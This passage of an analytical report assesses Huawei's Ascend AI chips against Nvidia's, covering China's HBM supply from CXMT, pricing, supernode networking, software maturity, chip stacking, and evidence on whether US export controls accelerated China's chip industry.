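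The resulting 240,000 chips are the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT, which has four stacks of HBM. Making them would take about 29 million gigabytes of HBM, allowing for packaging losses. Patel and colleagues had forecast that CXMT would make about two million stacks in 2026, or 32 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes each. The two forecasts are close, but both depend on SemiAnalysis's view of CXMT.

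### Whether production is on schedule

CXMT appears to have developed HBM3E on schedule but to be late in producing it in volume. Patel and colleagues thought CXMT would probably be able to make HBM3E in 2026, and at the end of August The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that it had begun making small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* put mass production in 2027 at the earliest. Risk production means making early batches before the manufacturing process is proven.

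The most detailed account, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), reported in late October that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, so each wafer gives CXMT well under half as much usable memory. One source said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. That could be too slow for the 950DT, which needs about 1 terabyte per second from each of its four stacks, while the HBM3 standard provides about 0.8.

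*China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips made with Chinese HBM in 2026 looks too high, because with a five-month lag, wafers that CXMT starts in November will not become finished chips until April 2027. The estimate could still be right if CXMT or XMC had quietly been making an older type of HBM since early in the year. Huawei has refused to name its supplier, so this cannot be ruled out.

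Huawei does not seem to be relying on CXMT for its next chip either. It plans to release the chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Huawei has told some customers the chip will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. Both Korean companies say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

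A broker in Shenzhen said that a single unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000. Reuters found that in September Huawei was quoting customers more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the whole card, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months before. The export controls are only partly responsible, because HBM is scarce worldwide, but Chinese buyers on the grey market typically pay several times the price outside China. The price of the 950PR also rose by about a third during the year, although it probably contains no HBM, possibly because customers who could not get the faster chips bought it instead or because its own memory became more expensive.

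At the end of November Huawei was preparing to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). More pins can carry more data without each running faster. They do not improve yield, and denser connections may reduce it.

### Supply to 2030

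Epoch AI has worked out what different supplies of HBM would mean for Huawei's output:

| Scenario | Huawei's annual output (H100e) | Share of Nvidia's 2028 output |
|---|---|---|
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | just under 1 million | about 1 per cent |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM added | about 11 million | about 11 per cent |
| 2030, optimistic growth of Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18 per cent |

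The smuggling scenario tests the argument, and Epoch AI calls it implausible. The extra memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and about $300 billion at the Shenzhen broker's price, which works out at $110 or more per gigabyte.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have about 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Huawei gets from Chinese factories. If Huawei obtained an additional ten times that domestic supply, it would match Nvidia in memory. Huawei would still produce only about a ninth as much computing power, because Nvidia's chips will do about nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. In 2026, Nvidia's chips do only 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, but Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM. Memory is therefore Huawei's main handicap now, and its weaker processors become nearly as important by 2028.

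Even 11 million may be too high, because the 2028 scenarios assume that Huawei can get all the processor dies it needs. If the Ascend 960 needs twice as much silicon as the 950, making 11 million of them would take roughly 90,000 SMIC wafers a month, more than SMIC's forecast capacity at 7 nm and below for 2027. On the other hand, H100e does not measure memory bandwidth. Measured by total memory bandwidth, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028.

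Epoch AI assumes that in 2030 Chinese manufacturers will together start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 per cent of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Some other estimates put total DRAM wafer starts at 1.4 million a month. Epoch AI's calculation also depends on the speed and memory of the Ascend 980, a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published.

Forecasts of Chinese memory production have risen quickly. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to reach 490,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2030. Analysts now expect it to triple its capacity by then, to about a million wafers a month. How much of that capacity CXMT uses for HBM is partly a commercial decision. The company is having a record year selling ordinary memory, and at current yields each wafer it moves to HBM produces mostly scrap.

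## How Huawei's AI chips compare with Nvidia's

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, can do about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and about a seventh as much as the B300, Nvidia's flagship of 2025. The gap in memory speed is much smaller and may disappear after adjusting for price. Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by linking far more of them into one machine, which works better for some tasks than for others. Its software is also well behind Nvidia's.

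### Arithmetic and memory

The table compares single chips by total processing performance (TPP). Most of the figures come from Epoch AI or follow from its estimates. The 960DT's memory speed comes from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

| Chip | First sold | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 3.35 |
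| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,500 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 8 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 8,000 | 4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | about 140,000 | 22 |
| Ascend 960DT | planned for early 2027 | 16,000 | 9.6 |

The total processing performance (TPP) of Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times that of Huawei's 950. The B300 uses about twice as much silicon, because its two dies are near the maximum size, while the 950's two dies are about 400 square millimetres each. The rest of the gap comes from the B300's denser transistors, higher power and differences in design.

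*China's AI Chip Deficit*, written by McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a lower estimate of about five times. McGuire, a former White House official who wants to keep the controls, compared Nvidia's best chip with the 910C because the 950 was not yet on sale. The gap also depends on the length of the numbers the chips process. Epoch AI compares the B300 and the 950 on 4-bit numbers. On 8-bit numbers, Nvidia's slightly older B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e and the 950 as about 0.5, again a gap of about five times.

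The 950's TPP is 36 per cent lower than the 910C's. McGuire thinks this could mean that Chinese factories were struggling, and that TSMC had made most or even all of the 910C's dies. A simpler explanation for most of the drop is that the 950's dies are 40 per cent smaller. The 950 is also faster at some work. The 910C cannot process 8-bit floating-point numbers directly, so it has to treat them as 16-bit numbers, at about 780 trillion operations per second. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 2,000 trillion at 4 bits.

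### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The two chips tie on memory speed per dollar, because the B300 has twice the memory speed at twice the price. Memory speed per dollar is the more useful measure for decode, the stage when a model writes its answer.

The tie depends on the assumed price, and other evidence on price is mixed. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) values a reported order for 160,000 chips by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each. But in September, Huawei was quoting customers about $37,000 each.

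| Chip | Price | Gigabytes per second per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | $40,000 | 200 |
| Ascend 950DT, DeepSeek's reported order | $16,000 | 250 |
| Ascend 950DT, Epoch AI's assumption | $20,000 | 200 |
| Ascend 950DT, September quotation | $37,000 | 108 |
| Nvidia H200, in a server sold in mainland China | $112,500 | 43 |

Chinese companies cannot legally buy the B300, which at the September price offers almost twice as much memory speed per dollar as the 950DT. One alternative is the H200, which costs about $900,000 in mainland China for a server with eight chips. At $37,000, a 950DT offers 2.5 times as much memory speed per dollar as the H200 and about 1.5 times as much arithmetic. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Nvidia, since the server price includes other parts. Still, American and Chinese restrictions have made Nvidia's chips so expensive in China that a much weaker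 Ascend can be the better buy.

### Huawei's roadmap

Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, set out the company's chip roadmap in the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. Huawei plans to double arithmetic speed with the 960 and again with the 970, which is due in late 2028. SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only about 20 per cent, so Huawei needs larger dies or more of them in each package to reach those speeds. Larger dies have lower yields, and a fault in a larger package wastes more good silicon and memory.

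Epoch AI expected the gap with Nvidia to widen from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027, as Rubin chips replaced the B300. Huawei has since moved the 960 forward from the end of 2027. It now intends to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of that year and the 960PR in the third, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). If Huawei keeps to this schedule, Rubin will have about 9 times the arithmetic speed of Huawei's best chip and 2.3 times the memory speed.

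Huawei's 960DT would roughly match the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 more than four years after the H100 began shipping. Its memory would be faster than that of Nvidia's B300, but this depends on memory chips that are scarce and largely Korean. Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, about four years after the B200's release.

### Whether the 950DT has shipped

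Huawei planned the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, and at least a few thousand appear to have reached data centres by then. In September, Huawei and China Telecom opened a cluster in Shanghai that can hold up to 1,024 of the chips. Another began operating in Shantou in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The Shantou cluster serves foreign customers, whose requests travel to China over undersea cables. It cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million), enough to buy at most about 4,000 cards at the September price.

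On 30 November Huawei also began renting Ascend 950 clusters to customers abroad, as TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports. Huawei has not published a shipment total, and the known clusters contain far fewer chips than the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimated for 2026. Since no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, the first chips probably contain foreign memory or Chinese memory from small early batches.

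DeepSeek has the largest known plan. It intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That would be equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, and half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year.

### Linking 384 chips

Large models do not fit on one chip, so operators split them across many chips, which must constantly exchange data. Huawei and Nvidia both sell systems that connect a fixed number of chips through an especially fast network. Huawei calls these systems supernodes. According to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*, Huawei's Eric Xu concedes that a single Ascend chip lags behind Nvidia's chips but is confident that supernodes make Huawei's products competitive.

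Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 chips in one rack with copper cables. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others. Data leaving the rack travels over a slower network at 100 gigabytes per second per chip, so programmers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside the rack.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, with optical links between the racks. Each chip can send about 400 gigabytes per second. The system has about 1.7 times the arithmetic speed, measured in H100 equivalents, and 2.1 times the memory speed of an Nvidia NVL72 built from B200s. But it needs more than five times as many chips, plus many more optical parts and switches, which use power and can fail.

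Both networks are non-blocking, meaning all the chips can send data at full speed at once, whichever chips they send to. One test is whether the links between two halves of the system can carry all the traffic when every chip in one half sends to a chip in the other. In the CloudMatrix, those links must carry about 77 terabytes per second, because 192 chips each send 0.4 terabytes per second.

### Why 8,192 chips are harder

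Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can connect up to 8,192 chips, each able to send 1 terabyte per second. A non-blocking network of that size, in which all the chips can send at full speed at once, would need to carry 4,096 terabytes per second between its two halves, more than 50 times as much as the CloudMatrix. Epoch AI says Huawei cannot build a non-blocking network that large.

Huawei connects its chips in a hierarchy. Sixty-four chips share a rack, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested. The advertised 1 terabyte per second is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. Data may reach a distant chip much more slowly, but outsiders cannot tell how much more slowly because Huawei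 has not published the capacity of the shared links.

Work that keeps moving large blocks of data between distant chips suffers most. Running a "mixture-of-experts" model should suffer less. Such a model consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The operator can spread the experts over hundreds of chips so that each chip stores and runs only a few, which suits weak chips with limited memory. The chips exchange many messages, but Huawei says 96 per cent of them are only two bytes long. Speed then depends more on how quickly a chip can send and receive messages than on the capacity of each link. The software still has to keep most traffic between nearby chips.

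Google also gives up uniform connections to build large systems, linking up to 9,216 of its own AI chips in a network where the connection speed between two chips depends on their positions. Huawei is therefore not alone in this approach, but there is little evidence from real workloads of how well its version performs.

The systems Huawei has shown so far are much smaller than the full design. The one it prepared for an October 2026 conference had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, according to *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026), and its cloud service also uses clusters of 1,024. A system of this size is a single pod and doesn't include the top layer of switches, where congestion is likely to be worst.

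McGuire raises a different objection in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview. He says that he and his government colleagues had always assumed China could link chips without losing performance, and he thinks the limit is how many such systems Huawei can make. Linking chips lets a developer take on a larger job but doesn't add to the country's total computing power. Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 supernodes based on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has 384 chips, they contain more than 384,000 in total, over a third of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to have made by the end of 2026.

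### Software and the failed DeepSeek run

CUDA is the software that programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. Such software decides how to divide a job among chips, when to move data and how to use memory, which can greatly affect performance. On the same type of Nvidia rack, SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for serving models and 9,228 with another.

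DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100. The chips' specifications imply about 79 per cent, so the share of its theoretical speed that the 910C reached was roughly three-quarters of the share the H100 reached.

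Training a model is harder than running one because thousands of chips must work together for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt them all. An operator answering users' requests can run many copies of a finished model on separate groups of chips and restart any group that fails. This probably helps explain why Chinese officials were willing to let companies import some Nvidia H200s for training but wanted them to run models on Chinese chips.

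The failed run involved one laboratory and an older generation of chips, and Huawei has since made Ascend easier to program. Earlier Ascend chips applied each instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, which is efficient but awkward to program and incompatible with code written for Nvidia. The 950 adds hardware for CUDA's style of programming, in which the programmer writes one small task and the chip runs many copies of it. Huawei used some of the chip's area for this hardware even while shrinking its dies. It has also published much of CANN's code and is adapting common AI tools such as PyTorch to work with Ascend.

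Epoch AI thinks CANN, Huawei's software for programming its AI chips, could become competitive with Nvidia's CUDA if laboratories use it heavily. CUDA improved partly because leading AI companies kept finding its weak points and Nvidia fixed them. Chinese laboratories short of computing power have good reason to help Huawei find CANN's weak points, and they often publish their models, which makes it easier to share details with a chip designer.

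DeepSeek's plan for 160,000 chips suggests that this is beginning. Huawei designed the 950DT for both decode and training, so the order alone does not show that DeepSeek has solved its training problems. Epoch AI finds that Chinese labs are using more domestic chips but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

### Stacking logic dies

Huawei's long-term answer to SMIC's limited transistor density is to stack one logic die on top of another, a design it calls LogicFolding. Hybrid bonding joins the two dies through tiny copper pads, which allow far more connections than the solder bumps in ordinary HBM. The transistors stay the same size, but about twice as many can fit in the same chip footprint.

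Stacking can also make a chip faster because some signals travel a short vertical distance instead of along a long wire across the die. The chip then needs fewer of the circuits that amplify signals on long wires. Huawei hopes eventually to stack memory on logic too. Data now enters and leaves a die through its edges, and doubling a die's length and width quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge available for moving data. Memory bonded to the die's face would avoid this limit.

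Huawei unveiled the first product with LogicFolding, the Mate XT 2 folding phone, on 7 September 2026 in *Extraordinary in Hand, Effortless in Control* (2026). Huawei reports that its 2026 phone chip with LogicFolding has 54 per cent higher density, 41 per cent lower power use and a 13 per cent higher peak clock speed.

Huawei must be counting transistor density differently from Ahmad and Wagner. It gives 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 phone chip, while they put SMIC's 2025 process at only 113 million. Huawei's figure for the folded chip is 238 million, 54 per cent higher than for the phone chip, which would put it above the 224 million of TSMC's N3P. Adding the same 54 per cent to Ahmad and Wagner's figure gives about 174 million.

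Phone chips come first because they are small. If the 137-square-millimetre chip from the earlier yield example has a 70 per cent yield, two randomly paired dies will both work about half the time. For 800-square-millimetre dies with a 12 per cent yield, the chance is between 1 and 2 per cent. For the 950's smaller dies, with a 35 per cent yield, it is still only 12 per cent. A factory can avoid these losses by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones, but it then has to place them individually instead of joining whole wafers.

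Heat is another obstacle, because an AI chip uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and stacking makes the heat harder to remove. Phones also sell in the tens of millions, which gives factories a lot of practice making their chips. Huawei plans several more generations of folded phone chips before its first folded AI chip, the Ascend 990, in 2030.

Export controls hinder chip stacking less than they hinder better lithography, because they do not cover most of the machines that align and bond wafers or dies. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter, though those sales may not all be for Huawei's project. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, but memory runs cooler than logic and tolerates defects better. Stacks of three or more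 layers will need more of the deep vertical connections that HBM also uses, and the controls cover some of the tools for making them.

Nvidia is likely to stack dies before Huawei does. Its Feynman chips, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on TSMC's 1.6 nm process. Epoch AI estimates that two such layers would hold over 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 137 million for Huawei's unstacked 2028 Ascend chip.

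### Other Chinese chip designers

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80 per cent of the AI computing power that Chinese chip designers produce. At that share, Huawei's expected 2026 output, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, would mean about 220,000 from all the other designers combined.

China's other AI chip designers include Cambricon, which specialises in AI chips, and Hygon, which also makes server processors. The internet companies Alibaba and Baidu also design AI chips, which they can use in their own data centres. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's founder, suggested in the McGuire interview that analysts could round these other designers down to zero. That is reasonable for a rough comparison with Nvidia but misleading within China, where their fifth of domestic production gives buyers who cannot get enough Ascends a meaningful alternative. However, these companies have little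 room to grow alongside Huawei, because they also need HBM and advanced Chinese factory capacity.

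## Whether the controls sped up China's chip industry

The US controls probably sped up parts of China's chip industry, especially its toolmakers and AI chip designers, because customers who used to buy foreign products turned to them. There is much less evidence that the controls brought China closer to the frontier. Beijing's campaign for self-sufficiency began long before October 2022, and much of the industry's recent growth has come from older types of chips and ordinary memory.

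Some critics think the controls backfired. When American chips and tools became scarce or unreliable, they say, Chinese buyers turned to Chinese suppliers they had previously avoided. Those suppliers earned more and improved their products with their new customers' help, and an alarmed government gave them more money. In CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Shivakumar and two colleagues suggest that the controls may be achieving what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, was more cautious, telling a House committee that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but might speed up Chinese chip development in the medium and long term.

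### What began before October 2022

The Chinese government called for self-sufficiency in chips in 2006 and launched its most ambitious programme, including a state chip fund, in 2014. In 2015 it published a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, its plan to replace imports in key industries. Allen quotes the roadmap's targets in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, the fullest reply to the argument that the controls backfired. Before 2025, Chinese firms were to supply 30 per cent of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm chips and produce immersion DUV lithography machines. They were to produce EUV machines before 2030.

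China's lithography target provides a rough test of whether the controls sped up its chip industry. Seven years before the October 2022 rule, Beijing set a deadline for producing immersion lithography machines domestically. Production reportedly began in July 2026, at least a year and a half late. If the controls sped up that work, they did not do so enough to meet the deadline.

The Chinese state was also funding chip toolmakers before the October 2022 controls. AMEC received an investment from the state fund in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

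Earlier American measures had already alarmed Chinese leaders. In April 2018 Washington cut off sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. Allen calls the effect on political and business leaders "massive". Beijing told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote chipmaking. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its production, although no significant American controls yet applied to YMTC.

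Chan describes two American shocks. The first was a set of measures that cut Huawei off from TSMC and kept EUV machines out of China, and the second was the controls of 2022 and 2023. American policy therefore partly caused what happened before 2022, but the October 2022 rule cannot have caused it.

### State money and chipmaking tools after the rule

In May 2024 China announced its third and largest state chip fund, worth $47.5 billion, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. Shivakumar and colleagues cite an estimate of $150 billion for all public funding since 2014, almost three times the $52.7 billion in the American CHIPS Act of 2022. In 2023 the government also created a Communist Party commission for science and technology, whose head also runs the group that directs research money to "bottleneck technologies", according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Beijing would probably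 have set up a third fund anyway, since it had already created two, but the controls may well have made this one bigger.

The October 2022 rule at first reduced China's purchases of chipmaking tools. China's imports of chipmaking machinery in November 2022 were 40 per cent lower than a year earlier (Edwards, *China’s Imports of Chip Manufacturing Equipment Fell 40%*, 2022). *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (2024) attributes a significant fall in American exports of processors and chipmaking tools to the rule, based on monthly world trade data up to September 2023.

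Chinese chipmakers then began to stockpile foreign tools. In October 2023 they imported $4.3 billion worth, about 80 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *China's chip tool imports rise 80% ahead of US restrictions*. By mid-2024 the heads of two Dutch toolmakers, ASML and ASM, were telling investors that Chinese customers needed time to "digest" what they had bought. Because they feared future controls, Chinese chipmakers for a while spent money on foreign tools that they might otherwise have spent on Chinese ones.

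Chinese toolmakers have since gained market share in China. Allen calculates that they supplied 9.6 per cent of the equipment bought there in 2023, and cites another estimate of 15 per cent. Shivakumar and colleagues put the toolmakers' share at 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. The sources may define the market differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Shivakumar and colleagues say the 35 per cent exceeds the 30 per cent target in the Made in China 2025 roadmap, but that target applied to equipment for 20 to 14 nm chips, whereas the 35 per cent covers the whole market. They acknowledge that the gains are probably in tools for older chips. Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60 per cent of certain furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines.

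Chinese toolmakers' research spending shows no clear break in 2022. Allen examined the accounts of the eight largest publicly traded toolmakers and found that this spending grew very fast both before and after the controls, though the percentage growth rate slowed somewhat after 2021. He suggests that earlier measures had already raised Chinese interest in local tools close to its limit, while the 2022 rule cut off the foreign parts and experts that toolmakers relied on.

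Those accounts leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which may have expanded fastest. A lower growth rate can also add more money when the starting budget is larger. For example, 30 per cent growth on a budget of 200 adds 60, more than the 40 added by 40 per cent growth on a budget of 100.

Restricting tools also helps Chinese toolmakers and hurts Chinese chipmakers. Naura gains when SMIC can't buy an American etching machine, but SMIC has to use a less proven tool or do without. Chinese toolmakers can therefore grow quickly while their customers' chips improve more slowly.

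### Market share and company accounts

Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023. By 2025 Chinese designers had 41 per cent, about half of it Huawei's, according to figures Chan cites from the research firm IDC. TrendForce, another research firm, projected that their share would be 50 per cent in 2026.

A rising market share can exaggerate an industry's growth when its main competitor is being shut out. Suppose Chinese companies buy 90 Nvidia chips and 10 Chinese ones in a year. If controls take away 75 of the Nvidia chips, the Chinese share rises from 10 to 40 per cent even though sales of Chinese chips have not grown. The 41 per cent Chinese share also includes many Ascend chips that contained TSMC dies and Samsung memory.

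Chinese output has grown too. Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Alibaba has delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E, and at least nine Chinese designers have each shipped or received orders for more than 10,000 chips, according to Shivakumar and colleagues. Most of these firms would have struggled to find so many customers if Nvidia's best chips had been freely available.

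The table gives the companies' latest quarterly revenue, for the third quarter of 2026 (for Nvidia, the quarter to 25 October). Yuan are converted at about 6.7 to the dollar.

| Company | Business | Revenue (billion dollars) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | AI chips | 0.53 | 104% |
| Hygon | Server processors and AI chips | 0.88 | 45% |
| SMIC | Contract chipmaking | 3.19 | 34% |
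| CXMT | Memory | 17.8 | 613% |
| Nvidia, data centres only | AI chips and systems | 107.6 | 110% |

Cambricon comes closest to supporting the claim that the controls backfired by helping China's chip industry. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue more than doubled to 9.5 billion yuan, and it made a profit of 3.7 billion. It also spent 45 per cent more on research than a year earlier, according to the company's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026). The filing lists only 123 million yuan in one-off government subsidies, a tenth of its research budget. That figure leaves out regular subsidies and indirect help, but it suggests that Cambricon now depends more on captive customers than on grants.

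Its stocks of chips and materials have grown to 11.7 billion yuan, more than its sales in those nine months. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) interprets this as the company locking in scarce supplies. The article also reports that MetaX, a smaller AI chip designer, expects a profit for the first nine months after a loss a year earlier.

Even with these advantages, Cambricon grew no faster than Nvidia's data-centre business, which has about 200 times its revenue.

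SMIC's growth comes less from advanced chips than its importance to Huawei might suggest. Its factories ran at 97.3 per cent of capacity, and consumer electronics brought in 40.6 per cent of its wafer revenue, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). SMIC can process the equivalent of 1.12 million 200-millimetre wafers a month, or about 500,000 of the larger 300-millimetre wafers used for advanced chips. Patel and colleagues forecast 60,000 advanced wafers a month for 2026, which would be about an eighth of that capacity. Advanced wafers sell for more, so their share of revenue is probably larger.

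SMIC said that demand for AI-related chips had exceeded its expectations. But the examples its co-chief executive gave were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, as Ma (2026) reported in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. These chips support AI processors, and SMIC can make them on older lines. China accounted for 90.8 per cent of SMIC's revenue.

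CXMT's result owes most to a DRAM shortage unrelated to the controls. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive credited greater output and higher prices during the shortage, which began in 2025. CXMT's profits can pay for more factories and research, but so far they come from ordinary memory, not HBM.

The controls may have contributed to the growth in older chips. Allen argues that Chinese firms unable to buy the most advanced tools bought more of the older ones and concentrated on dominating the market for older chips. This could become a serious problem for Western makers of car and appliance chips, but it does little to close the gap in AI processors.

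Some of the evidence against a speed-up is also weak. Shivakumar and colleagues note that China's output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8 per cent in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls", but the controls were in force for less than three months of that year.

### Studies of Chinese firms

Economists usually measure the effect of a policy by comparing changes at affected firms with changes at similar unaffected ones. That is hard with the October 2022 rule because it covers the whole country, so few Chinese firms in the same business were unaffected. Most studies therefore examine an earlier rule or the Entity List.

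The clearest evidence that export controls can backfire comes from 2007, when the United States restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. American officials had proposed controls on 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data running to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported goods in the 59 restricted categories with firms that had imported only goods in the other 18.

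Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent, and imports from all countries by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers only partly filled the gap. The affected firms raised research spending by 49 per cent and patent applications by 41 per cent. Their Chinese suppliers filed 361 per cent more patent applications related to the restricted goods, but from a low base, since they became only 4.4 percentage points more likely to file any.

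American officials chose the 18 categories mainly by how useful each product was to the military, and Beijing had begun its own push for strategic technologies a year earlier. Some of the extra research might therefore have happened without the controls, although it was concentrated in firms the state did not own. Patents are also an imperfect measure of ability. *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) finds that Chinese patents have become narrower and less innovative over time.

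*Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found the opposite for firms on the Entity List. It identified 182 such firms in patent records and compared those listed between 2013 and 2019 with similar unlisted firms. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or by 14 per cent after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors.

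Cao and colleagues also found that patenting fell in fields that used the blacklisted firms' technology but rose modestly in fields that supplied it. Liu and colleagues likewise found more patenting among suppliers, so studies of two different policies support that part of the backfire argument. The results for the targeted firms may differ because the 2007 rule removed particular imports, while the Entity List can cut a company off from almost all American goods and discourage Americans from working with it.

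Blacklisting has also made firms smaller. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 blacklisted firms with similar ones between 2012 and 2024. On average, listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent, with no significant effect on profit or solvency. These figures are relative to the comparison firms, so a blacklisted firm that grew more slowly than its peers would also show a reduction.

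The sample includes only firms that kept reporting for several years after they were blacklisted, which excludes most firms that failed and all those blacklisted after 2022. The average firm had about 640 employees, and the average result can be a poor guide to large companies with state backing. SMIC, for example, has been blacklisted since 2020 and now reports record revenue. The economists also could not see whether firms moved business to new affiliates that were not on the blacklist.

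Several other studies find that blacklisted firms step up their research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports a 16.6 per cent rise in research intensity in the year after blacklisting, partly because of government subsidies. Research intensity usually means research spending divided by revenue, so it can rise just because revenue falls. If a company kept its research budget unchanged but lost 14 per cent of its revenue, its research intensity would rise by about 16 per cent.

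These studies support the claim that controls make Chinese suppliers try harder. They measure patents, spending and revenue, and none of them tests whether China reached a given process node or level of chip performance sooner than it would have without the controls.

### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia and its supporters argue that American companies should sell to China to keep Chinese developers on American technology. René Haas, the head of the chip designer Arm, sided with Nvidia in June 2025, saying that controls force "other ecosystems to grow up" (quoted in Liu et al.). His concern applies most clearly to software, because Chinese laboratories short of Nvidia chips have good reason to help Huawei improve its software. Chan says these laboratories' work with Huawei and Cambricon could produce a system that needs no American technology.

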